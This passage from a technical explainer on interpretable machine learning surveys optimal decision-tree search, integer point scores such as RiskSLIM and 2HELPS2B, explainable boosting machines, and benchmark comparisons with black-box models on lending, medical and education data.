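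A black box can speed up this search, and the lender can discard it afterwards and use only the small tree. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), the analyst first trains boosted trees and then limits GOSDT to the cut-off points that appear in them, perhaps five income levels instead of thousands. This is a guess that the other cut-offs aren't needed. The analyst also guesses that a small tree will not correct the boosted trees' errors, which raises the lower bounds and lets GOSDT drop more families. With a reference model of 40 one-question trees, GOSDT reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial optimal-tree program on the COMPAS and FICO data, and the two did about equally well on test data. The guesses weaken the proof, because a wrong guess can remove the best tree from the search.

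Rudin and colleagues report that GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO loan data. The tree correctly classified about 72% of borrowers in both the training and the test data.

### Listing every good tree

A loan officer may dislike the best tree for reasons the objective leaves out. For example, the tree might approve an applicant with three late payments and refuse a similar one with two. With GOSDT, the analyst would have to add a constraint and rerun the search after every complaint.

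TreeFARMS, a 2022 program based on GOSDT, instead finds the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees. It drops a family of trees only if the family's bound is worse than the best objective by more than the set's margin. For the COMPAS data, one such search produced 1,365 trees. Users can browse such a set with TimberTrek, a visual tool, or write a short loop to pick out trees with a particular property, such as those in which more late payments never lower the predicted risk. The same loop can find the tree with the smallest gap in error rates between two groups. Users can also check whether every good tree uses a certain variable.

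The trees on the list have nearly the same value on the training objective, but their other properties are less certain. If an analyst picks the fairest-looking of 1,365 trees, part of its apparent fairness is probably luck, so she should measure its fairness again on records she didn't use to choose it.

The analyst must set the margin before running TreeFARMS, which can sort the trees only after it has found them all. If the margin is too wide, the list may be too large to compute. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents SORTD, a program that produces trees in order, starting with the best, so the analyst can stop whenever she has enough. SORTD is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS when both produce the same list.

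### Faster searches in 2025 and 2026

Babbar and colleagues gained speed by giving up some of the guarantee. They noticed that the questions close to the leaves of near-optimal trees are often the ones a greedy program would pick. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily below. In the example with A, B and C, a thorough search of the first question is enough. When SPLIT tries A first, the greedy method picks B on both sides, and the tree makes no errors. After settling the top of the tree, SPLIT can replace the greedy parts with the best subtrees for those groups.

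SPLIT took about 10 seconds to build a tree with up to five levels from data on bicycle hire in Washington, while GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds. The two trees were about equally accurate on test data. LicketySPLIT, an even greedier version, usually took about a second.

In 2026 Heile and colleagues applied a similar idea to the full list of good trees. For each possible question, their program, PRAXIS, quickly builds a good tree on both sides. If the combined objective is over the limit, it drops the question. They compared it with the two exact programs on trees with up to five levels, a λ of 0.02 and a margin of 3% of the best objective:

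| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no variables | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | did not finish | did not finish | 40 minutes |

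"Did not finish" means the program exceeded 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory. The exact programs' running time depends more on the number of variables than on the number of records. SORTD took far longer on 5,000 records with 472 variables than on 253,680 records with 33. PRAXIS also slows down when there are many good trees to list, and it took 50 minutes on one dataset with only 3,140 records.

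PRAXIS can miss trees, because the tree it quickly builds on one side of a split may be worse than the best one there. Where the exact list of trees was available, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. Its best tree also matched that of an exact solver on every dataset where both finished. These results suggest that PRAXIS rarely misses the best tree, although it can't prove that the tree it finds is the best.

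### Optimal and greedy trees compared

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own programs, often in Rudin's group. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison, on 109 datasets. The team works in Delft, outside Rudin's group, but used a solver that some of its members had built.

In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn reported that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART on new data, but in 2021 Zharmagambetov and colleagues found that CART often did better. Van der Linden and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to tree size. The 2017 study gave both methods the same depth limit, while the 2021 study let CART grow up to 30 levels and the optimal trees had no more than four.

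The Delft group found that, under the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART trees on test data by 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. So for someone who needs to read the tree, the main benefit of optimal search is a smaller tree at the same accuracy. On electricity-price data with about 10,000 training records, for example, an optimal tree with eight leaves was roughly as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100.

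More data did not remove the difference between optimal trees and CART. Van der Linden and colleagues generated records from a hidden tree with eight leaves. With enough records, both methods predicted perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves. When they limited CART to the hidden tree's depth, its accuracy stayed at 98%. Optimal trees also still did better than CART when the researchers flipped some outcomes at random, which is encouraging for noisy problems such as loan defaults.

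Billa and colleagues, however, found in 2026 that GOSDT and ordinary greedy trees predicted about equally well on 79 classification datasets, with the greedy trees slightly better. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Delft study, because the greedy trees could have up to six levels and were much larger than GOSDT's.

GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train as the greedy trees. Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an "interpretability tax", and found that methods that search for sparser models or smoother curves generally take longer to train. They allowed at most five minutes for each final fit, so the extra time would hardly matter to a bank that updates its loan model once a year. It matters more when an analyst must fit hundreds of versions or retrain every hour. Their benchmark did not include SPLIT or PRAXIS, which would probably have reduced the difference.

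### What an optimal tree does not guarantee

Most of these programs accept only yes-or-no variables, so analysts have to turn income into questions such as "is income above $40,000?". If 5,000 borrowers all have different incomes, there are 4,999 places to cut. Analysts usually keep only a few, and the program then finds the best tree for those cuts. Even a cautious shortcut, such as never cutting between two borrowers with neighbouring incomes and the same outcome, can reduce accuracy. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

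Van der Linden and colleagues tried several ways of cutting numerical values into ranges and found that the choice hardly affected their comparison. The choice may matter more when listing all the good trees. *ArborEnum* (2026), which introduces the first exact method for listing trees that uses the order of numerical values, reports that coarse cuts can miss many good trees and important variables.

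Depth is another constraint. The Delft group's solver was practical for trees of depth four on 100,000 records with up to about 250 yes-or-no variables, or on a million records with up to about 150. The group considers trees deeper than five levels hard to optimise. This limit matters little to a loan officer, since a tree with five levels can already have 32 leaves, but it rules out patterns that need a deeper tree.

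The proof of optimality also covers only the training data. If λ is too low, the optimal tree will fit chance patterns in that data. In the Delft experiments, optimal trees with a fixed depth and no further tuning did worse than greedy ones on small samples. The problem disappeared when the researchers tested several tree sizes on held-back data and chose the best. Some earlier studies had skipped this step, which helps explain why optimal trees had a reputation for overfitting.

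Even the best tree may be the wrong kind of model when the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the variables, because a tree can only approximate such a sum in steps. When van der Linden and colleagues generated data of this kind, CART without a size limit was more accurate than the optimal trees because it could use many more leaves. A lender with such data would do better to search for a good point score, which adds up the variables directly.

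## How point scores and additive models are fitted

People added up points by hand long before computers could choose the points. In 1928 Ernest Burgess published a score that gave American prisoners 0 to 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. His categories included "ne'er do well" and "recent immigrant", as Rudin recounts. Doctors still use many such scores. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give the example of CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts chose its variables and points: one each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a past stroke. A 78-year-old with hypertension scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 4%.

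### Why rounding fails

Analysts who have data usually fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers. The weights add up to the log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of about −2.2.

Suppose three risk factors for default each have a weight of 0.4, and borrowers with none of them have a risk of 10%. A borrower with all three has log odds of −2.2 + 1.2 = −1.0, or a risk of 27%. But rounding the weights to whole numbers turns each 0.4 into 0, so the rounded score gives her no points and a risk of 10%. Ustun and Rudin saw an extreme case of this in data on 41,188 telemarketing calls. When they limited the model to five variables, rounding removed all of them, and every customer got the same score.

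Limiting the number of variables contributes to the problem. The usual way to fit a sparse logistic regression is to penalise large weights until most of them reach zero. This penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so more of them fall below 0.5.

An analyst can multiply the weights before rounding them. Multiplying by 12.5 turns each 0.4 into 5 points, but the borrower's 15 points are then no longer log odds, and reading them as log odds would make her default look almost certain. On data about released prisoners, a score that Ustun and Rudin built this way had an AUC of 0.692, close to the 0.699 of their own method, but its predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for their method. The comparison is a little harsh, since an analyst could convert the points back before calculating a risk. Ustun and Rudin tried a standard correction of this sort,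 and it helped, but some groups with higher scores still had lower actual risks.

### RiskSLIM: choosing whole numbers from the start

RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin's program, avoids rounding a finished model by searching for the best whole-number points directly. In the version Rudin describes, every variable gets between −10 and 10 points, and the program minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + λ × number of variables used,

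where n is the number of records, sᵢ is person i's total score including a fixed starting value, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. As with trees, λ is a price, here the price of a variable.

The first part of the formula is the logistic loss. For each person, it equals −log of the probability the score assigned to the actual outcome. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%, so a confident mistake increases it a lot. Minimising this loss therefore tends to give well-calibrated risks.

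With 40 variables there are 21^40 possible sets of points, about 10^53. Integer programming, a general method for finding the best whole-number solution, works well when the formulas are linear. The logistic loss is curved, so RiskSLIM approximates the curve from below with straight lines called cutting planes.

For example, suppose a score has only one risk factor, and 70% of people with that factor have the outcome. The program must choose how many points, b, to give the factor. The score starts at zero, so b points mean a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−b)), and the average loss for these people is log(1 + e^b) − 0.7b. This loss curve is bowl-shaped, so its tangents never rise above it. Each time the program tries a value of b, it adds the tangent at that point to its set. It then finds the whole number at which the highest of these tangents is lowest, and tries that number next.

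| Points tried | True loss | Slope of the tangent | Lowest loss the tangents allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.20 | −1.307, at 10 points |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.30 | 0.493, at 1 point |
| 1 | 0.613 | 0.03 | 0.613, at 1 point |

After calculating the loss for only 3 of the 21 values, the program has proved that no whole number of points can have a loss below 0.613. Since 1 point has that loss, it is the best value.

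With many variables, the simple version of this method stalls because it has to solve a full integer problem after every new cut, and each problem is harder than the last. On an artificial dataset with 20 variables and 50,000 records, it got stuck at the 86th round and had only a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM instead runs a single branch-and-bound search. It first lets the points be fractions, which makes each step a fast linear problem. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 2.4 points for age, the program splits the search into scores with at most 2 points for age and scores with at least 3. It adds a cut only when all the points are whole numbers. On the same dataset, RiskSLIM found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in about four hours.

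Ustun and Rudin tested RiskSLIM on six real datasets, allowing at most five variables per score and 20 minutes per run. It proved its score optimal on two datasets. On the other four, it stopped with a gap of 3.5% to 28% between its best score and the theoretical limit. Even so, its scores on those four generally had better calibration and AUC than those from the rounding methods.

The search can also enforce an expert's requirements, for example that a past seizure must never lower the predicted risk. If a score is proven to be the best that meets all the requirements and still predicts badly, the requirements are too strict.

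### FasterRisk: nearly as good in much less time

In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give up the proof of optimality for speed. Their program starts with fractional weights and adds one variable at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at every step so that one bad early choice does not ruin the result. It then swaps single variables in the best model for others and keeps the versions that fit almost as well. Finally, it turns each of these models into a point score.

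For that last step, the program tries about 20 multipliers. If it multiplies the three weights of 0.4 by 2.5, each factor gets exactly 1 point, and dividing the total by 2.5 before converting it to a risk gives the correct 27%. When the multiplied weights are not whole numbers, the program rounds them one by one, choosing up or down so that each rounding offsets the errors of the earlier ones. There is a proven limit on how much this rounding can increase the loss.

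The multiplier also removes a restriction in RiskSLIM, where one point always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. In a FasterRisk score for breast lesions, one point multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which allows finer distinctions. A FasterRisk score can beat a provably optimal RiskSLIM score because the proof covers only scores with the coarser steps.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, RiskSLIM could not finish within 15 minutes for scores with more than two variables on the COMPAS data or more than one on the FICO loan data. FasterRisk finished within minutes and had a higher AUC, even when RiskSLIM was allowed an hour. FasterRisk also returns a collection of scores. Two of its scores for breast lesions use different variables but have similar test AUCs (0.853 and 0.859), so a doctor could choose the one that makes more medical sense.

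### The 2HELPS2B seizure score

The best-known RiskSLIM score in practical use is 2HELPS2B, which intensive care units use to judge how likely a patient is to have a seizure. Most seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, so doctors have to look for them in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The score's name is a reminder of its six items:

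| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard EEG patterns at more than 2 cycles a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three particular patterns, two of them on one side of the brain | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Past seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The log odds are the patient's total points minus 3. A patient with a past seizure and epileptiform discharges has 2 points, log odds of −1 and a risk of 1/(1 + e^1), or 27%. If the recording also shows brief rhythmic discharges, she has 4 points and a risk of 73%. A patient with no points has a risk below 5%.

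Ustun and Rudin built the 2HELPS2B score with Massachusetts General Hospital from 5,427 recordings made in 41 hospitals, with 87 possible variables. It predicts whether a patient who has spent 24 hours in intensive care will have a seizure in the next 24, which happened in 12.5% of cases. On held-back recordings, the score had an AUC of 0.819, and its predicted risks were off by 2.7 percentage points on average. A logistic regression with 26 variables and fractional weights reached an AUC of 0.845, so the short score is somewhat less accurate.

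The doctors then asked for a score that was even quicker to use, with at most four variables and several other restrictions. RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801 and proved it optimal on the training data. The best score from rounding methods had an AUC of only about 0.75. An analyst who had tried only those methods would have blamed the doctors' restrictions for the lower AUC, although the loss came mostly from the method. A fifth variable would have raised the AUC to 0.816, but it was not worth including because it took too long to check.

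The held-back recordings came from the same hospitals as the training data. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, researchers have since validated 2HELPS2B for critically ill patients and for people with acute brain injuries in emergency departments and intensive care. This validation supports its predictions but does not show that patients do better when doctors use it.

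The most direct benefit would be better use of monitoring. Continuous EEG is laborious and expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that long monitoring of some patients can leave others without it. A hospital could use the score to stop monitoring low-risk patients early. It is less clear whether finding more seizures saves lives. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to at least 30 hours of continuous EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Continuous EEG detected more seizure activity, but similar shares of both groups had died by six months. A trial of 2HELPS2B would therefore have to measure monitoring hours and missed seizures as well as deaths.

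*Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* also examines whether high scores are associated with death in hospital and slow recovery of consciousness. The study is retrospective, so it can help with prognosis but cannot measure the effect of using the score.

### How an EBM learns its curves

A point score has to divide a variable like age into a few ranges, and somebody has to choose where each range begins. An additive model can learn a whole curve instead. For a yes-or-no outcome it has the form

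log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p),

where each f is the curve for one variable and β₀ sets the average risk. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first implementation of the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

The EBM, like boosted trees, is built from small trees. Its curves all start flat. The program takes one variable, say debt, and uses it alone to fit a small tree to the model's current errors. If people with debts above 40% of their income default more often than the model predicts, the tree splits there, and the program slightly raises the debt curve to the right of that point. It then does the same for income, credit history and every other variable, and starts again with debt. After thousands of rounds, the program adds up all the debt trees to get a single curve with many small steps. The 300 boosted trees in the earlier loan example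 cannot be combined this way, because each mixes several variables.

The program makes only a tiny correction each time. If the corrections were large, it would attribute any pattern shared by several variables to whichever came first. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) explains that a very low learning rate, which keeps each correction small, makes the order of the variables irrelevant.

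Separate curves cannot capture how variables combine, for example when high debt matters much more for people with short credit histories. The EBM can therefore add terms for pairs of variables. It fits the single curves first, then adds the pairs that best explain the remaining errors. Each pair becomes a heat map, with one variable on each axis and colours showing how much risk the pair adds or subtracts. Testing on held-back data determines how many pairs to keep.

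### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known additive model predicts deaths from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program that learned readable rules from the data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

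The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent people with asthma home without that care. The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for the planned trial.

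In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model with pairs to data from the same project, on 14,199 patients with 46 variables each. Of the 1,035 possible pairs, the model used 10. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above boosted trees at 0.849 and logistic regression at 0.843. (Comparisons across many datasets come in the next section.)

The asthma effect appeared again, this time in a graph that anyone could see. The graphs also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list and suggests that the old neural networks had probably learned these patterns too. Nobody noticed because the rule-learning program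 had produced no rules about them.

An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The program centres every graph on zero, so removing one does not push predictions up or down overall. But the expert cannot learn from the data how far to raise the asthma risk, because almost all the patients with asthma received intensive treatment. Related variables, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same effect. The repaired model would probably do worse on the old test data, because the patients in it had received the same treatment, so someone choosing between the two versions on accuracy alone would pick the dangerous one.

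Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original graph suits an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair only when doctors use it to choose patients' care.

An explained black box might also have revealed the asthma effect, as with the errors in the New York power grid data. The additive model has a clearer advantage for repairs, because an expert can change one graph and know exactly how every prediction will change.

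### When there are too many curves

Nobody can add up 40 curves in their head, so a model of that size is not simulatable in Lipton's sense, but people can still read it one curve at a time. Without pair terms, a change in debt has the same effect on the log odds whatever the other 39 values are. A refused applicant who knows her total score and has the debt curve can therefore work out how much debt she needs to pay off. She could not work this out from a SHAP chart.

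Pair terms make a variable's effect harder to read. If debt appears in one curve and four heat maps, a reader has to check all five, and the effect she finds for one person no longer holds for someone with a different credit history. Forty variables have 780 possible pairs, so the number of pairs an analyst allows can matter more than the number of curves.

Caruana and colleagues suggest that when a model has fewer than about 50 terms, experts should see all of them, in the order and groups the experts are used to. With more terms, examining each one carefully gradually becomes impractical, and they recommend sorting the terms by importance. Their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,400 terms. An expert who spent five minutes on each term would need a little over three hours for a model with 40 terms and more than nine working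 weeks for this one.

For that model, they instead explain single patients by listing the terms that add most to each one's risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The four largest terms were counts of the patient's hospital stays, with 4 in the last 3 months, 10 in the last 6 months, 19 in the last 12 months and 40 over the patient's lifetime. Together, these terms tripled the odds of a return to hospital.

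These four curves are hard to read separately. A patient with ten stays in the last six months must have had at least ten in the last year, so it makes little sense to ask how the prediction changes with one count while the others stay fixed. Even a short additive model can mislead readers in this way, and a later section covers how often this happens. An analyst could replace the four counts with one or two and check on held-back data whether the predictions get worse.

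## Accuracy compared on tabular data

On the pneumonia records, an additive model ranked patients slightly better than boosted trees did. A result on one dataset may not hold on another, so researchers have compared interpretable models with black boxes on dozens of datasets at a time. Their results disagree, partly because they chose different interpretable models. Some tried only plain logistic regression, which cannot fit a curved relationship unless an analyst adds terms for it.

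### The FICO credit challenge

FICO released records of about 10,000 credit applicants, with 23 facts about each, for a competition in explainable loan models. Rudin's group entered a model that combined ten small additive scores into a final score. Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that it had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806. The most accurate black box, a set of boosted trees, reached 73%, and the black box with the best AUC, a small neural network, reached 0.80. IBM won first prize with a model that uses only six questions and has an accuracy of 71.8%. A lender using IBM's model would misjudge about 200 more applicants in every 10,000 than one using Rudin's.

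These figures come from a group that tested its own model, but a public benchmark has since confirmed that the gap is tiny. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on the same data. An EBM and boosted trees both had an AUC of 0.799, the best model had 0.801, and logistic regression had 0.786.

### Counts over many datasets

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou compared simple rules, trees and linear models with black boxes on nearly 100 classification datasets. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge summary that members of the team co-wrote, reports that on almost 70% of the datasets a simpler model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. The abstract of their journal article, *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, instead reports a trade-off on 69% of the datasets, usually small but in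 a few cases very large. Both statements can be true if the summary counts small losses as none. The study is therefore better evidence that large losses are uncommon than that most datasets show no loss.

Kruschel and colleagues tested additive models, the most flexible of the common interpretable types, more thoroughly, using twenty datasets. Billa and colleagues call the results strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but consider the selection of datasets narrow.

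In medicine, the best-known comparison is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues of 71 studies that predicted patients' outcomes with both logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two did equally well on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by about the difference between an AUC of 0.70 and one of 0.77, which suggests that careless testing can create a gap. However, the review predates the current black boxes, and logistic regression was the only interpretable model it covered. TabArena has newer results on hospital records that also include an EBM.

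### TabArena's 51 datasets

Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 after inspecting them by hand. They removed duplicates, artificial data, images turned into tables, and data where a random split into training and test records would be misleading. They ran most models with default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and chose the best settings on held-back training data. They also tried averaging several versions of the same model. They trained about 25 million models, which took about 15 years of computing time.

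TabArena tested the EBM fairly. The EBM's developers supplied its range of settings, and an exemption from the one-hour limit on training slightly favoured it. The benchmark also included logistic and linear regression, but not optimal trees, rule lists or point scores. Its results therefore compare black boxes with a large additive model, but not with one small enough to fit on a card. The best EBM entry averages several EBMs, which makes it harder to read than a single one unless someone merges their curves.

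TabArena ranks models with the Elo system from chess. Two models play a match on every dataset, and the one with the lower error wins, however small the margin. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their matches. A lead of 160 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.4)), or about 72%. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings always has 1,000 points.

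Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied these ratings from the official leaderboard in June 2026. The last column follows from the formula.

| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model | 1,673 | 91% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,433 | 72% |
| EBM | 1,272 | – |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

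The EBM performs worse than boosted trees on most datasets but better than a tuned random forest, which is also a black box, on nearly two-thirds of them.

### How large the wins are

An Elo rating says nothing about the size of a win. Beating the EBM by 0.001 counts for as much as beating it by 0.1. Erickson and colleagues also published the results for each dataset, and these AUCs, for the tuned and averaged versions, show how much the margins vary:

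| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, FICO data | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Serious late payment of loans | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Return to hospital, diabetes patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
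| Whether an airline passenger is satisfied | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On the first three datasets, the EBM closes roughly 90% of the gap between logistic regression and the best model. On a fourth lending dataset, with only 1,000 applicants, it closes less than half the gap, but scores vary by about 0.02 from one test split to another. A lender that tries only logistic regression could easily conclude that it needs a black box when an additive model would be enough.

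The airline gap is larger than it looks. The EBM puts 1.4% of passenger pairs in the wrong order, nearly three times LightGBM's 0.5%. It does even worse at predicting the noise an aircraft wing section makes in a wind tunnel, where its typical error is a third larger than LightGBM's and 80% larger than the best model's. This fits the argument that the gap narrows when outcomes depend more on chance, since chance affects physical measurements less than loan defaults. The coupon data fit the argument less well. A driver's choice is also partly random, yet the EBM trails by 0.045, perhaps because the choice depends on combinations of the coupon, the time and the passengers that an additive model misses.

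Erickson and colleagues also calculate how much each model's error would fall if the analyst switched to the best model for that dataset. On the late-payment data, the EBM's error (1 − AUC) is 0.135 and the lowest is 0.133, a reduction of about 1.5%. On the coupon data, the reduction is 23%. Over all 51 datasets, the average reduction is 14.4% for the EBM, 8.3% for boosted trees (LightGBM) and 30.6% for linear models. On average, the EBM is therefore closer to boosted trees than to linear models, but boosted trees also fall well short of the best model for each dataset.

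Two features of TabArena's design limit what a bank can infer from its results. It does not build better variables from the data in each table, and Erickson and colleagues say that doing so could change the ranking. Without this step, TabArena cannot test Rudin's claim that interpretable models help people improve the data. It also tests models on random splits, so its results may not hold if a bank's future applicants differ from its past ones.

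### Interpretable models compared with one another

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues covers 216 datasets, more than TabArena, but it compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another. Without any black boxes in the comparison, it cannot show whether interpretable models match their accuracy.

The benchmark does help in choosing among interpretable models. On 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, generally did best. On 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which method would do best from properties such as the number of records, the balance of outcomes and how well a straight line separates the two outcomes, but found no useful guidance. An analyst predicting default or arrest therefore has to try several interpretable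 models. TabArena tried only a few, so another interpretable model might have done better than the EBM on some of its yes-or-no datasets.

### Tabular foundation models take the lead

The most accurate models are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on a great many tables, most of them artificial. A lender, for example, gives the model its past loans and their outcomes along with a new application, and the model makes a prediction in one pass without changing its weights. TabPFN-3 works this way, as does Google's TabFM, which *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) presented in June.

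The lead on TabArena changes quickly. TabPFN-3 was the top single model in June 2026, but *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which lists 99 methods, reports that at least eleven entries had passed it by the end of October. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* puts the newest foundation models' win rate at about 83% on another benchmark, TabBench V2, which has 189 classification tasks.

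Ratings from different lists are not comparable, because they depend on which other methods are included. TabPFN-3 has 1,673 points on the June board, 1,626 in the list of 99, and 1,729 among the 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026). Even the gap between the same two methods can change. LightGBM led the EBM by 240 points on the original 2025 board and by 161 a year later, which does not necessarily mean that EBMs have improved.

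The comparison now supports Rudin's argument less well, because an interpretable model that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best black box. TabPFN-3 leads the EBM by 401 points, which means it should win ten of every eleven comparisons between them. But the margins on noisy data can still be tiny. The best model on the FICO data in 2025, an earlier TabPFN, beat the EBM by only 0.002. Newer versions may have widened that margin, but they cannot predict the part of default that is due to chance.

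These models also make it easier to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. TabPFN-3 needs no tuning and takes about five seconds per thousand records on a graphics processor. A lender can run such a model on its own data, compare its accuracy with that of the lender's EBM or rule list, and decide whether the difference matters, without using the black box to judge applicants.

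### Danish students and a digital lender

Two recent studies used data from institutions that might adopt such a model. In Denmark, 25% to 30% of students drop out of higher education. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) used national records to predict before admission who would finish a degree. Logistic regression and boosted trees, with school grades and the chosen programme as inputs, both had an AUC of 68.5%. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reached 69.6%, and an older type of network for sequences had 67.4%. A ranking by grade average and programme reached at most 64.6%.

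The transformer received the full sequence of grades, while logistic regression and the boosted trees received only summaries. Its lead may come partly from this extra detail rather than only from its complexity. An analyst could try to narrow the gap by giving the other two models better summaries, such as whether a student's grades rose or fell over time.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a much wider gap. On 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year, a neural network had an AUC of 0.792 and logistic regression 0.734. That difference matters to a lender choosing between those two. But logistic regression was the only interpretable benchmark, and on TabArena's three larger lending datasets an EBM closed most of the gap between logistic regression and the best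 model. If it did the same here, its AUC would be about 0.786. This is a guess based on other lenders' borrowers, and the lender could check it in an afternoon by training an EBM on its own data.

Alcarva also found that the neural network treated a disadvantaged group worse than logistic regression did. A common measure divides that group's approval rate by the other applicants' rate, so 1 means equal rates. This ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. One correction raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, so a lender that must keep approval rates close may be able to use only part of the black box's advantage.

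### What one point of AUC means for people

Suppose 10,000 students are due to start a degree and 3,000 of them would drop out. The government cuts places by 10%, as Denmark recently did at its universities, and the universities turn away the 1,000 students with the highest predicted risk. To get from an AUC to a number of people, assume that each model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for future dropouts and one for future graduates. Then

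AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations and Φ is the normal distribution function. The AUC of 0.685 gives a distance of 0.68, and 0.696 gives 0.73. Placing the cut-off so that exactly 1,000 students lie above it produces these numbers:

| Ranking | AUC | Future dropouts turned away | Future graduates turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 300 | 700 |
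| Grade average and programme | 0.646 | 513 | 487 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 | 577 | 423 |
| Transformer | 0.696 | 595 | 405 |

The transformer's lead of 1.1 points spares 18 future graduates out of 10,000 students, while replacing the grade average with logistic regression spares 64. On the real data, Nielsen and colleagues found that replacing the grade average helped even more. Among students admitted on their grades, the bottom tenth chosen by any of the models graduated at a rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than the bottom tenth chosen by grade average.

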